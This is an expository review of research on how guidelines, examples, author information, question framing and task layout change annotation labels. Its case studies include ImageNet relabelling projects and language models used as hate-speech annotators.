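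For three of the four kinds of bias, the choice of definition had the largest effect on articles with middling ratings. The same study also used four language models as annotators, and their ratings mostly depended more on the definition than people's did. GPT-4o's average rating for linguistic bias moved by up to 1.47 points between definitions, compared with 0.84 for people. These are older models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. All four models reported nearly constant confidence, so a client would have had no warning that another definition would have changed the ratings.

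In the other experiment, detailed rules for difficult cases lowered agreement. For *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025), two groups of 53 people labelled 252 deliberately ambiguous sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. One group received a few lines of instructions with two examples. The other received a definition of sentiment, three examples for each label and rules for nine types of sentence. The researchers expected more agreement in the second group, but its alpha was 0.50, compared with 0.59 in the first. When participants relabelled some of the sentences a week later, those with detailed instructions were no more consistent with their earlier labels than those with minimal instructions.

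The gap was widest for sentences with two opinion holders or two targets, such as "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude." Under the detailed rules, this sentence is mixed, but it becomes negative if the waiter was "very rude", because the stronger feeling decides the label. Annotators therefore had to judge how strong each feeling was, and people judge that differently. The minimal instructions gave the same sentence as an example of "mixed" and had no rule about strength, so annotators could answer "mixed" whenever they saw something good and something bad. The results fit this explanation. The majority votes of the group with minimal instructions matched the intended label for half of the two-target sentences. The intended labels for these sentences were split evenly among the four options, so a group that got the mixed and neutral sentences right and called all the others mixed would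 also score about half.

The detailed group's majority vote matched the client's intended label for 86% of all sentences, compared with 79% for the minimal group. The gap was smaller for individual answers, which matched 70% of the time, compared with 67%. A client who looked only at alpha would have picked the minimal instructions and received labels further from what they wanted. Äyräväinen and colleagues think instructions work better when annotators are engaged and when the rules fit the way people would label anyway. They found that many participants simplified the task despite the guidance.

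Worked examples seem to help more than extra description in some projects. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) reports three rounds of labelling for careless arguments in reviews of research papers, such as the complaint that a topic is too niche. Agreement (kappa) was 0.32 with the first guidelines, 0.36 with revised guidelines and 0.48 once the researchers added an example for each class. But the researchers had decided to treat the guidelines as precise once agreement was high enough, so they would have kept revising until it rose. Annotators applied the categories more consistently by the third round, but this doesn't establish that they got better at spotting careless reviewing.

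### Examples that annotators copy

The clearest evidence on examples comes from projects in which annotators write text instead of choosing labels. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks (standard tests) of language understanding. The dataset creators had given online workers a short task description and some examples, usually questions, and asked them to write more. The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each set of instructions, then searched for it in the finished dataset.

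On average, 72.7% of the examples in the instructions had the same pattern, and it recurred in 60.5% of what the workers wrote. The figures for eight of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Benchmark and task | Most common pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ, asking for clarification | "Are/Would/Do you …" | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| MC-TACO, how long events last | "How long …" | 100% | 87.6% |
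| SciQA, science | "What is/are …" | 100% | 84.5% |
| DROP, calculating from a text | "How many yards/points …" | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Quoref, what words refer to | "What is the name …" | 36.4% | 60.0% |
| HotpotQA, combining several facts | "Which/What is …" | 87.5% | 54.2% |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | "How do/can …" | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| HybridQA, combining texts and tables | "Which is …" | 29.4% | 15.1% |

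In the other six (CosmosQA, DuoRC, MultiRC, QASC, ROPES and WinoGrande), the pattern appeared in between 21% and 84% of the test items.

To check whether workers wrote "How long" simply because it is the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks from instructions with or without examples. "How long" began 68% of the duration questions when there were examples and 38% when there were none. For "What is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. The test was small, and the task itself accounts for some of the pattern, since "How long" was common even without examples, but the examples evidently made both phrases much more common.

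The copying affected the models of the time. The researchers trained versions of T5 and BART, two language models from around 2020, and a specialised model for DROP. When they trained the smaller T5 and the DROP model only on questions with the common pattern, the average score was 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. On DROP, the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. After training on the full dataset, the DROP model scored 78.9 on the questions without the pattern, so its earlier low score came from the narrower training set, not simply from harder questions.

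The gap was smaller when models were trained on the full dataset, as most developers do. The scores were 56.4 against 52.4 for the smaller models and 54.8 against 53.4 for the larger T5, while BART's gap was about five points at both sizes. Scores on these benchmarks therefore somewhat overstated what the models could do, because most of the test questions also followed the patterns from the instructions. Current models are far more capable, and these gaps don't predict how they would do. But the test sets still have the same composition, so a perfect score on the MC-TACO duration questions mostly shows that a model can answer questions beginning with "How long".

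Annotators who choose labels cannot copy the wording of an example into the dataset. Any influence from the examples appears only as a shift in how often annotators use each label, which is much harder to detect afterwards than copied wording.

### Telling annotators about the speaker

A client can also change the labels by adding information to an item. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. The dialect includes expressions that its speakers find harmless but outsiders may find rude. A toxicity detector widely used at the time gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%.

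The researchers showed 1,351 tweets to three separate sets of workers and collected five answers per tweet in each condition. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect that software had detected, and the third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. With no extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they knew the likely race. When workers were asked whether the tweets offended them personally, the figures were 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0%, and only the effect of race was statistically significant.

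The instructions in both conditions also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and those for the race condition included examples by Black authors marked as not toxic. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may have learned which answer the researchers expected. Sap and colleagues mention that workers may also have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and note that about 75% of them were white. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about the author can also feed an annotator's prejudices. People who hold racist beliefs may well interpret the line about race differently. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), later research found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American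 English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

For most datasets of the period, annotators saw only the text. Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two of these datasets, one of which supplied the 200 tweets for the experiment on guidelines. The classifier trained on that dataset wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the other dataset wrongly applied the label "abusive" to 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

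These error rates treat the datasets' own labels as correct. If annotators had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that did the same was counted as correct, so the true error rates may be higher. Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). The classifiers were simple by today's standards, but a stronger model that matches the labels more closely would also reproduce this bias. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the labels from the dialect and race conditions, so the benefit for a finished system remains untested.

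### The case for one standard

Many clients need every annotator to apply the same rule. If a hospital wants software to outline tumours, annotators have to treat the surrounding swelling the same way, or the measured size of a tumour will depend on who drew the outline. Someone who enforces a law has to use its definition of an offence, whatever they think of it. Social media companies moderate by written policy, and Röttger and colleagues mention leaked 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators. A user whose post is removed can reasonably expect the same post from somebody else to be removed too.

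If outsiders can read the written rules, they can also criticize the client's choices. Someone who thinks that migrants deserve full protection can object to the clause that makes them a "quasi-protected category", whereas a dataset of uninstructed opinions has no such clause. Collecting opinions properly is also expensive, because it takes many people to represent a population. In one project that Röttger and colleagues cite, 641 people rated the toxicity of only 15 posts.

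When annotators follow a narrow rule, the label reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the rule. If a thousand annotators agree under such a rule that "migrants are filthy" may stay online, their agreement is not evidence that the sentence is harmless. Adding annotators can reveal mistakes in applying the rule and unclear wording, but it cannot reveal that the rule is wrong. The rule's author also decides whose objections count, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views can get lost at this stage if the people who hold them don't help write the guidelines.

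No set of rules covers every item, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. A client who wants to know how far its guidelines depart from what people think could ask a separate group for their own opinions on a sample of the posts. That would cost much less than labelling everything twice, and it would show which labels in the sample rest on the guidelines alone.

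## Checking a proposed label or choosing among labels: the case of ImageNet

Annotators given the same definition can produce different labels if the client asks them a different question. The best-documented example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare image-recognition models. Its most popular version has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has exactly one label. A model's reported accuracy on ImageNet is usually the share of validation images for which the model's top guess matches that label.

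### How a search query became a label

ImageNet's creators took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how they queried several image search engines for each class. For the dog breed "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog", and they used several languages to find more pictures. The query fixed the label in advance, so a photograph that came up for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

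Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the results. They saw the name and definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of photographs, and ticked every photograph that contained an object of that class. According to the creators' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they encouraged workers to select images regardless of clutter, hidden parts or the number of objects, because they wanted varied scenes. At least ten people voted on a first sample of images from each class, and these votes determined how much agreement the remaining images needed. A good consensus might take five voters for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat".

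Extra votes protect against careless clicking, but they don't help when everybody makes the same mistake. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the annotators saw no alternative labels, so they couldn't tell which details mattered. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. An annotator who sees a small shaggy dog under the heading "Lhasa apso" and doesn't know that similar breeds have their own classes has little reason to reject the photograph. The annotators also couldn't correct a label. If the search engine had returned a Shih-Tzu for "Lhasa apso", they could only remove the photograph or keep it under the wrong name.

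### One photograph under two questions

Suppose a search for "Lhasa apso" returns a photograph of a Shih-Tzu sitting beside a soccer ball. ImageNet has classes for both breeds, the similar-looking Tibetan terrier, and soccer balls. Nine annotators check each label without seeing the other three. Nine more see all four labels at once and pick one for each object.

| Label | Annotators who accept it when it appears alone | Annotators who pick it from the list |
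|---|---|---|
| Lhasa apso | 8 | 2 |
| Shih-Tzu | 8 | 6 |
| Tibetan terrier | 6 | 1 |
| Soccer ball | 9 | 9 |

ImageNet's creators would have collected only the eight votes out of nine for "Lhasa apso", since that was the search term, and the photograph would have entered the dataset under that label. Annotators who see the whole list instead produce two labels, "Shih-Tzu" and "soccer ball". This is an improvement only if they can tell the breeds apart. Otherwise, the most popular guess becomes the label.

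### How many labels people accept

Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators both questions about 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. To find plausible alternatives to the official label, they pooled the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 labels per image. Annotators then judged each label separately, in grids of 48 photographs like those of the original project. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as the official one. They often accepted several labels, sometimes as many as ten, even for photographs in which people saw only one object.

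The study's quality check probably inflated these numbers a little. Every grid contained at least five control images that already had the label in question. The researchers discarded work from people who ticked too few of these, but the check would not have excluded someone who ticked every photograph.

In the next stage, new annotators saw one photograph with a short list of the most widely accepted labels. They picked one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. The researchers used this question for the 6,761 images on which the official label had a strong alternative. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most annotators named a main object other than the one in the official label. For example, photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often showed a whole military uniform, which annotators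 considered the main object.

Annotators also settled on far fewer labels for the main object when they could compare the options. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that much of the confusion had come from asking about each label in isolation, not just from the annotators' lack of expertise. But the format accounts for some of the drop. A label counted if at least two people chose it, and each of the nine annotators could name only one main object, so at most four labels could count, compared with all 14 in the grids. An annotator who couldn't decide between two breeds could accept both in the grids but had to pick one from the list.

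Some confusion came from the classes themselves, and no question put to annotators could have removed it. For example, "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, though their Wikipedia links overlapped. For several such pairs, none of the models did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

In the same year, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set with a question that combines the two approaches. Annotators saw up to eight candidate labels together and answered yes, no or maybe to each, so they could compare labels without having to choose only one. The comparison showed that an image labelled "quill" was of a feather boa and one labelled "passenger car" was of a school bus. The project ended with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers set aside the other 3,163 because they had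 no label left. They didn't recheck the roughly 25,000 images on which every model in their pool agreed with the official label, so mistakes that the models shared with ImageNet remained.

Beyer and colleagues also found that models had learned to guess which object the search query had named. A photograph of a desktop computer, for example, usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own classes. A model that recognised all the objects and picked one at random would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the best models then available matched it 71% of the time. Guessing the query this way raises a model's ImageNet score without helping people who use the model on their own photographs.

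### Selection frequency and the attempt to copy ImageNet

A photograph's selection frequency is the share of annotators who tick it for a given label. If seven out of ten do, the frequency is 70%. Researchers treat this as a measure of how easily people recognise the class in the photograph.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues used this measure to build ImageNet-v2, a new test set that was meant to be as difficult as the original. They collected new photographs from Flickr, had annotators check them, and matched the selection frequencies to the original's class by class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a frequency between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish pictures had to be in that range. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

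Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this gap to luck in the voting. As an invented example, suppose there are only two kinds of photograph: clear ones, which 80% of all possible annotators would tick, and unclear ones, which 60% would tick. With ten annotators, a clear photograph gets exactly eight ticks about 30% of the time and an unclear one about 12% of the time. If the fresh pool holds three unclear photographs for every clear one, 55% of its photographs with eight ticks are unclear. ImageNet's photographs had already been through a vote, so suppose they include three clear ones for every unclear one. Then only 12% of those with eight ticks are unclear. Both groups have eight ticks per photograph, but their true selection frequencies average 78% for the old photographs and 69% for the new ones.

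Using more annotators reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a share n / (n + k) of the copied dataset has the intended difficulty, and the rest is as difficult as the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of annotators per image, and k depends on how selection frequencies vary across the pool. With k = 4, the value underlying one of their illustrations, 29% of the dataset has the wrong difficulty with ten annotators per image and 9% with forty.

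The researchers then had 40 people judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht's team had measured 71% and 73%. After they corrected for the remaining bias, the estimated gap in model accuracy fell from 11.7 percentage points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, instead attribute the gap to scoring each image against a single label. They cite an estimate that 34.4% of the images in the new set have several valid labels, compared with 30.0% in the old one, so models lose more points there for naming an object that is in the picture. When they gave each of 315 models as many guesses as an image has valid labels, the gap also shrank substantially. A photograph with several objects may well get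 fewer ticks too, so the two explanations probably overlap. Adding up the shares of the gap they cover would therefore be a mistake.

### ReImageNet and its changing guidelines

The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators worked through all 50,000 validation images, drew boxes around the objects and labelled each box. By their count, 33.3% of the images have several labels, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. In the wrongly labelled images, the annotators found either no object from any of the 1,000 classes (3.8% of all images) or only objects from classes other than the original label.

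The new labels changed the scores of some models much more than others. The table gives accuracy on the images that contain at least one listed object:

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose language model that accepts images) | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (same type) | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 (same type) | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (matches images to text) | 85.8% | 88.4% |
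| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Under the new labels, a model scores a point for naming any valid object in the image, which makes the test easier for every model. EVA-02's score hardly rises because it also loses points wherever it had reproduced a wrong label. On images with a single correct label that differs from the original, GPT-5.4 gets 46% right and EVA-02 gets 36%.

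Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, since they had already studied ImageNet's flaws, but they soon had to change them. At first, annotators were supposed to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context after zooming in, so the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The team then asked annotators to label whatever stands out on first viewing. Other questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face, came up in the group chat or when several annotators labelled the same images as a check. The team added tags for imitations and reflections so that users of the dataset can decide whether to count them.

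The 33.3% figure therefore results partly from the instructions. Earlier relabelling projects found several labels on 11% to 22% of images, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original rule to label everything.

They also rewrote class definitions to fit the photographs. "Tiger cat" contained striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. "Ear, spike, capitulum" officially refers to spikes of grain, but most of the pictures showed corn. The team preferred renaming a class to discarding its images, which keeps the benchmark usable. But if the search engine consistently returned the wrong thing for a class, a new definition can turn those mistakes into correct labels. The share of wrong labels would presumably be higher than 12% if measured against the original WordNet definitions.

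The annotation tool had two buttons that the original annotators lacked, "Not sure" and "None of ImageNet classes". Annotators who were unsure about a box could mark it for a second look without choosing a class.

### Predictions on the annotator's screen

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so relabelling projects use models to suggest labels to annotators. In both projects from 2020, people could choose only among the official label and labels that models had proposed, so they couldn't select a correct label that was neither. ReImageNet's annotators could use any class, but for each image the tool displayed 20 predictions from one model and suggested boxes from another. Volkov and colleagues admit that such predictions "may still nudge annotators towards certain labels", as suggested answers do in many other tasks. Annotators can also more easily miss an object that isn't among the suggestions.

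At an earlier stage of the project, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 of the classes and then re-examined the 2,972 images on which their labels contradicted the official one. For each image, annotators saw four anonymous suggestions in random order: the official label, the team's first relabelling and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the first relabelling, annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs. These label changes raised GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the re-examined images from 34% to 55%.

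Much of this increase probably comes from real corrections, because the annotators had overlooked things, and they rejected the model's answer about half of the time. But an annotator who merely found a suggestion persuasive would have raised the score in the same way. A second group would have to recheck the same images without suggestions to distinguish corrections from persuasion. The difference matters because researchers later use these labels to score models of the same kind.

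### Test sets that inherit the errors

Many later benchmarks reuse ImageNet's photographs or its classes. To estimate how many wrong labels they contain, Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. These shared answers are rarely wrong on ReImageNet. In six later benchmarks, they contradicted the label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ReImageNet, and the team attributes the excess to wrong labels. By this estimate, at least 433 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs on which an older model failed, are mislabeled, as are at least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on sketches and unusual photographs as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful.

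Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied benchmarks that, like ImageNet-A, keep only the images that models get wrong. This is a common way to make a test harder, but it also keeps images that models are marked wrong on because the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 ImageNet-trained models on the validation set and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. According to ReImageNet, 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all validation images with a clear verdict. Only 11% were what the designer of a hard test wants: correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no model could name anything present.

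One published benchmark of this type, ImageNet-Hard, took about half of its images from ImageNet. Guo found that for 32% of these, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. The labels in ImageNet-A were much better. One annotator judged a sample without seeing any model's answer and found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet itself. For ImageNet-A, people were asked to select clear photographs of single objects after the model had failed, which probably helped.

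These error rates also depend on who did the relabelling. The estimated share of wrong labels in ImageNet is 15.7% instead of 11.1% if we use the labels by Beyer and colleagues. Guo found that the two projects agree for only 86% of the images on whether the official label is right.

Clients still ask annotators to confirm one label at a time. *ImageNet-D* (2024) presents a set of artificially generated images that several models misclassify. Workers saw one proposed category and answered whether they could recognise the object, with a warning that it "may have rare backgrounds, textures, materials, or styles". They also answered whether the object could be used as the proposed one. The warning is fair, since the images are meant to be strange, but it gives workers another reason to say yes when in doubt.

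### What the simple question made possible

The strongest argument for the original procedure is its low cost. Tsipras and colleagues paid 20 cents for a grid of 48 photographs and 8 cents for a choice about a single photograph, with nine annotators for each. At those rates, checking one label costs about four cents per photograph and choosing among several costs 72 cents, or roughly $40,000 against $720,000 for a million photographs. The short lists of rival labels also came from models trained on ImageNet, and those models did not exist when its creators started.

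Models trained on these labels got better at more than guessing search terms. Beyer and colleagues note that methods that raised ImageNet scores usually worked on other tasks too. On the improved labels they collected, accuracy rose from 63% for AlexNet, the model that made ImageNet famous in 2012, to over 90% for the best models of 2020. Correcting the labels doesn't change the rankings much. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard with corrected labels, models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

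As models improved, however, gains on the official labels carried over less to the new ones. Each extra point on the official labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The researchers also removed about a tenth of the training images, those whose labels a strong model contradicted. This raised a standard model's accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4% in a training run of ordinary length, and from 75.9% to 77.4% in a run ten times as long. The gain was presumably larger in the longer run because a model learns wrong labels better when it sees them more often.

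These reasons justify the simple question much better for the training set than for the validation set. At the rates above, having people choose among labels for 50,000 validation images would cost about $36,000. The creators had no models to propose rival labels, but they could have taken them from neighbouring WordNet entries and shown "Lhasa apso" beside other small shaggy dogs. Annotators would still have needed to know the breeds and would still have missed the soccer ball, but they would have seen that there was a distinction to make.

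Errors in the labels mattered little while models were far less accurate than the labels. According to ReImageNet, a model that named only objects present in the picture could match at most 88% of the official labels. EVA-02 matches 90.7%, so it must be repeating a labeling error on at least one image in forty.

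## Screen layout and question order, for people and for language models

The annotators who relabelled ImageNet gave different answers when they saw rival labels side by side instead of one at a time. Survey researchers have studied effects like this for decades. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) uses that research to explain why the layout of a labelling task should also affect the labels.

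To save effort, many people who answer questionnaires pick an answer that seems good enough without weighing the others, and some give a false answer when the true one would bring up more questions. People also respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones. All these effects are stronger for opinions than for facts, and whether a tweet is hateful is closer to an opinion.

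### Skipped questions and earlier tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, looked for such effects in hate-speech labels. An early presentation of the study by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describes the set-up. The researchers had 1,007 people label 20 tweets in one of three ways. Some chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither". Others first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech, and only those who said no went on to a question about offensive language. The rest started with offensive language, and only those who said yes went on to hate speech. (Half of the participants could also answer "don't know".)

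Kern and colleagues report the rates for the first two labels, and "neither" is what remains:

| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three answers | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, "yes" ends the item | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, "no" ends the item | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-question versions, the answer that let annotators skip the second question was more common than in the other versions, as one would expect if some of them were saving effort. But the version that starts with offensive language also gives annotators no way to label a post hateful but not offensive. An annotator might see the post about people who "ruin every street they move into" that way, since it contains no rude word. After answering no to the first question, the annotator would never see the question about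 hate speech.

The tweets that people had already seen also affected their labels. Participants labelled tweets of middling severity as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after worse ones. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) reports further evidence that judgements depend on the order of the items. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after a run of highly subjective texts, the next ones seemed more objective than they otherwise would have. Every annotator on that project saw the texts in a different random order. Shuffling prevents a single order from biasing everyone's answers in the same direction, but the effect then appears as disagreement between annotators, which the client may mistake for a difference of opinion.

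A client can also use this effect deliberately. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people labelled items after a step meant to draw out their lived experience, and 44 labelled the same items without it. The first group rated the items more harmful on average (3.12 against 2.78), and their labels for each item varied more. Such a step suits a descriptive project better than a prescriptive one.

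### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, in which people could not skip a question by giving a particular answer. They took 3,000 tweets from a collection of about 25,000 and recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each person was randomly assigned to one of five layouts and labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout. Two people's data were lost, which left 44,900 ratings.

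| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two rounds: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two rounds: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

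Everyone read the same tutorial and definitions, so apart from chance differences between the groups, the rates differ by about seven percentage points because of the layout. The single screen gave the lowest rate for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

The researchers offer two explanations for its low rates. People may have ticked one box and moved on, even when both applied. Or seeing the two labels together may have made them think too hard about how the labels differ. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not adding a version with the boxes in reverse order.

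The history of the tweets suggests another explanation. The collection's original annotators had to choose between hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues found this too restrictive and allowed both labels, but their tutorial still defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". It then contradicted this definition with an example of a tweet that contained both. Annotators who took the definition literally would never tick both boxes. The contradiction probably had the most influence on the single screen, where the two boxes were next to each other.

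Question order had a smaller effect. People labeled more tweets as hate speech when that question came first, whether the two questions were on separate screens or in separate rounds. For offensive language, order had this effect only in the two-round layouts, where people labeled 59.0% of tweets offensive if the question came in the first round and 54.4% if it came in the second. Fatigue could explain this drop, because people in the second round were labeling the same 50 tweets again.

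To measure how much individual labels changed, the researchers took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts in pairs. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures overstate the effect of layout, because different people worked on each layout. Two groups of three people using the same layout would also disagree on many tweets, but no layout had a second group, so the researchers couldn't measure how many. The tweets were also harder than usual, because the researchers deliberately included many disputed cases. The original annotators had disagreed on 64% of the tweets.

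### What the layouts did to classifiers

Kern and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model from 2018. They kept 750 tweets for testing and scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. On test labels from all five layouts combined, the scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The classifier trained on the single-screen labels scored lowest for offensive language.

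The layout used to collect the test labels made a clearer difference to classifiers' scores than the layout used to collect the training labels. For example, classifiers for offensive language scored below average on single-screen test labels, whereas classifiers for hate speech got their highest scores on them. A developer who compares two classifiers tested on labels from different layouts could therefore mistake an effect of the layout for a difference in quality. Classifiers did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, so they do not seem to have learned a different idea of hate speech from each layout.

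The classifiers also agreed with one another about hate speech (alpha of 0.75 to 0.84) much more than the groups of annotators had. Training on thousands of labels averages out individual annotators' mistakes and quirks, so much of the disagreement between the groups probably came from these. Layout had a modest effect on the classifiers, but its effect on a published statistic, such as the share of tweets that contain hate speech, is more serious because nothing in the calculation corrects a rate that is too high or too low.

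### The same tweets under 12 task designs

In 2023, Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether language models are vulnerable to the same effects. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, have since given the 3,000 tweets to seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They kept the definitions and instructions constant and varied three things:

- whether the prompt asked for both labels together with offensive language first, for both together with hate speech first, or for each label separately
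- whether it contained one tweet or six
- whether it also asked for a confidence score from 0% to 100%

This makes 12 designs, and a researcher could reasonably choose any of them. Each model labelled every tweet three times under every design.

The labels hardly changed when the researchers repeated the same design with the same model (median kappa 0.91), but the median fell to 0.76 when they compared two designs. They had merged the three runs into a majority label before this comparison, which removes some random variation, so the drop comes from the designs. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was lower still, at 0.54.

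Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this range comes from the choice of model. Averaged over designs, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, and the older, cheaper GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. GPT-5.4 was the most stable of the seven models when the design changed, but a check for stability alone would not reveal that its rate was well below those in all five human layouts (26.8% to 33.5%).

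The designs shifted the models' labels in different directions. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by an average of 5.9 points, but much of this came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate fell by 20 points. The other six models' rates fell by an average of 3.5 points. For hate speech, six tweets per prompt raised the rate in three models and lowered it in four, so a correction that works for one model can make another's labels worse.

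Showing both questions together also affected people and models differently. It lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points among people and raised it by 2.7 points among models when the offensive-language question came first. Reiter and colleagues conclude that you can't predict how a model will respond from a trial with people. That seems right, but some of the contrast may come from the answer format. People could tick one box and leave the other empty, while the models had to write an explicit answer to both questions.

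### How the uncertainty adds up

Suppose a researcher has one model label 3,000 tweets to estimate what share of tweets are offensive. The usual margin of error accounts only for chance in which tweets were sampled. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much wider the margin gets when it also accounts for the other choices behind the estimate.

They started with the standard deviation, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays from its average. For offensive language it is 0.75 percentage points from sampling alone. Repeating the same prompt adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.36 points, changing the design adds 5.60, and changing the model adds 3.25. Standard deviations can't simply be added together, but their squares, called variances, can if the sources are independent:

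0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25² = 0.56 + 0.13 + 31.36 + 10.56 = 42.6

The square root of 42.6 is about 6.5, and multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 12.8 points in either direction. Sampling alone would give 1.5. The table shows how the margin grows with each source, in percentage points:

| Source of variation added | Offensive language: standard deviation | Offensive language: margin so far | Hate speech: standard deviation | Hate speech: margin so far |
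|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tweets are in the sample | 0.75 | ±1.5 | 0.86 | ±1.7 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | ±1.6 | 0.38 | ±1.8 |
| Task design | 5.60 | ±11.1 | 5.72 | ±11.4 |
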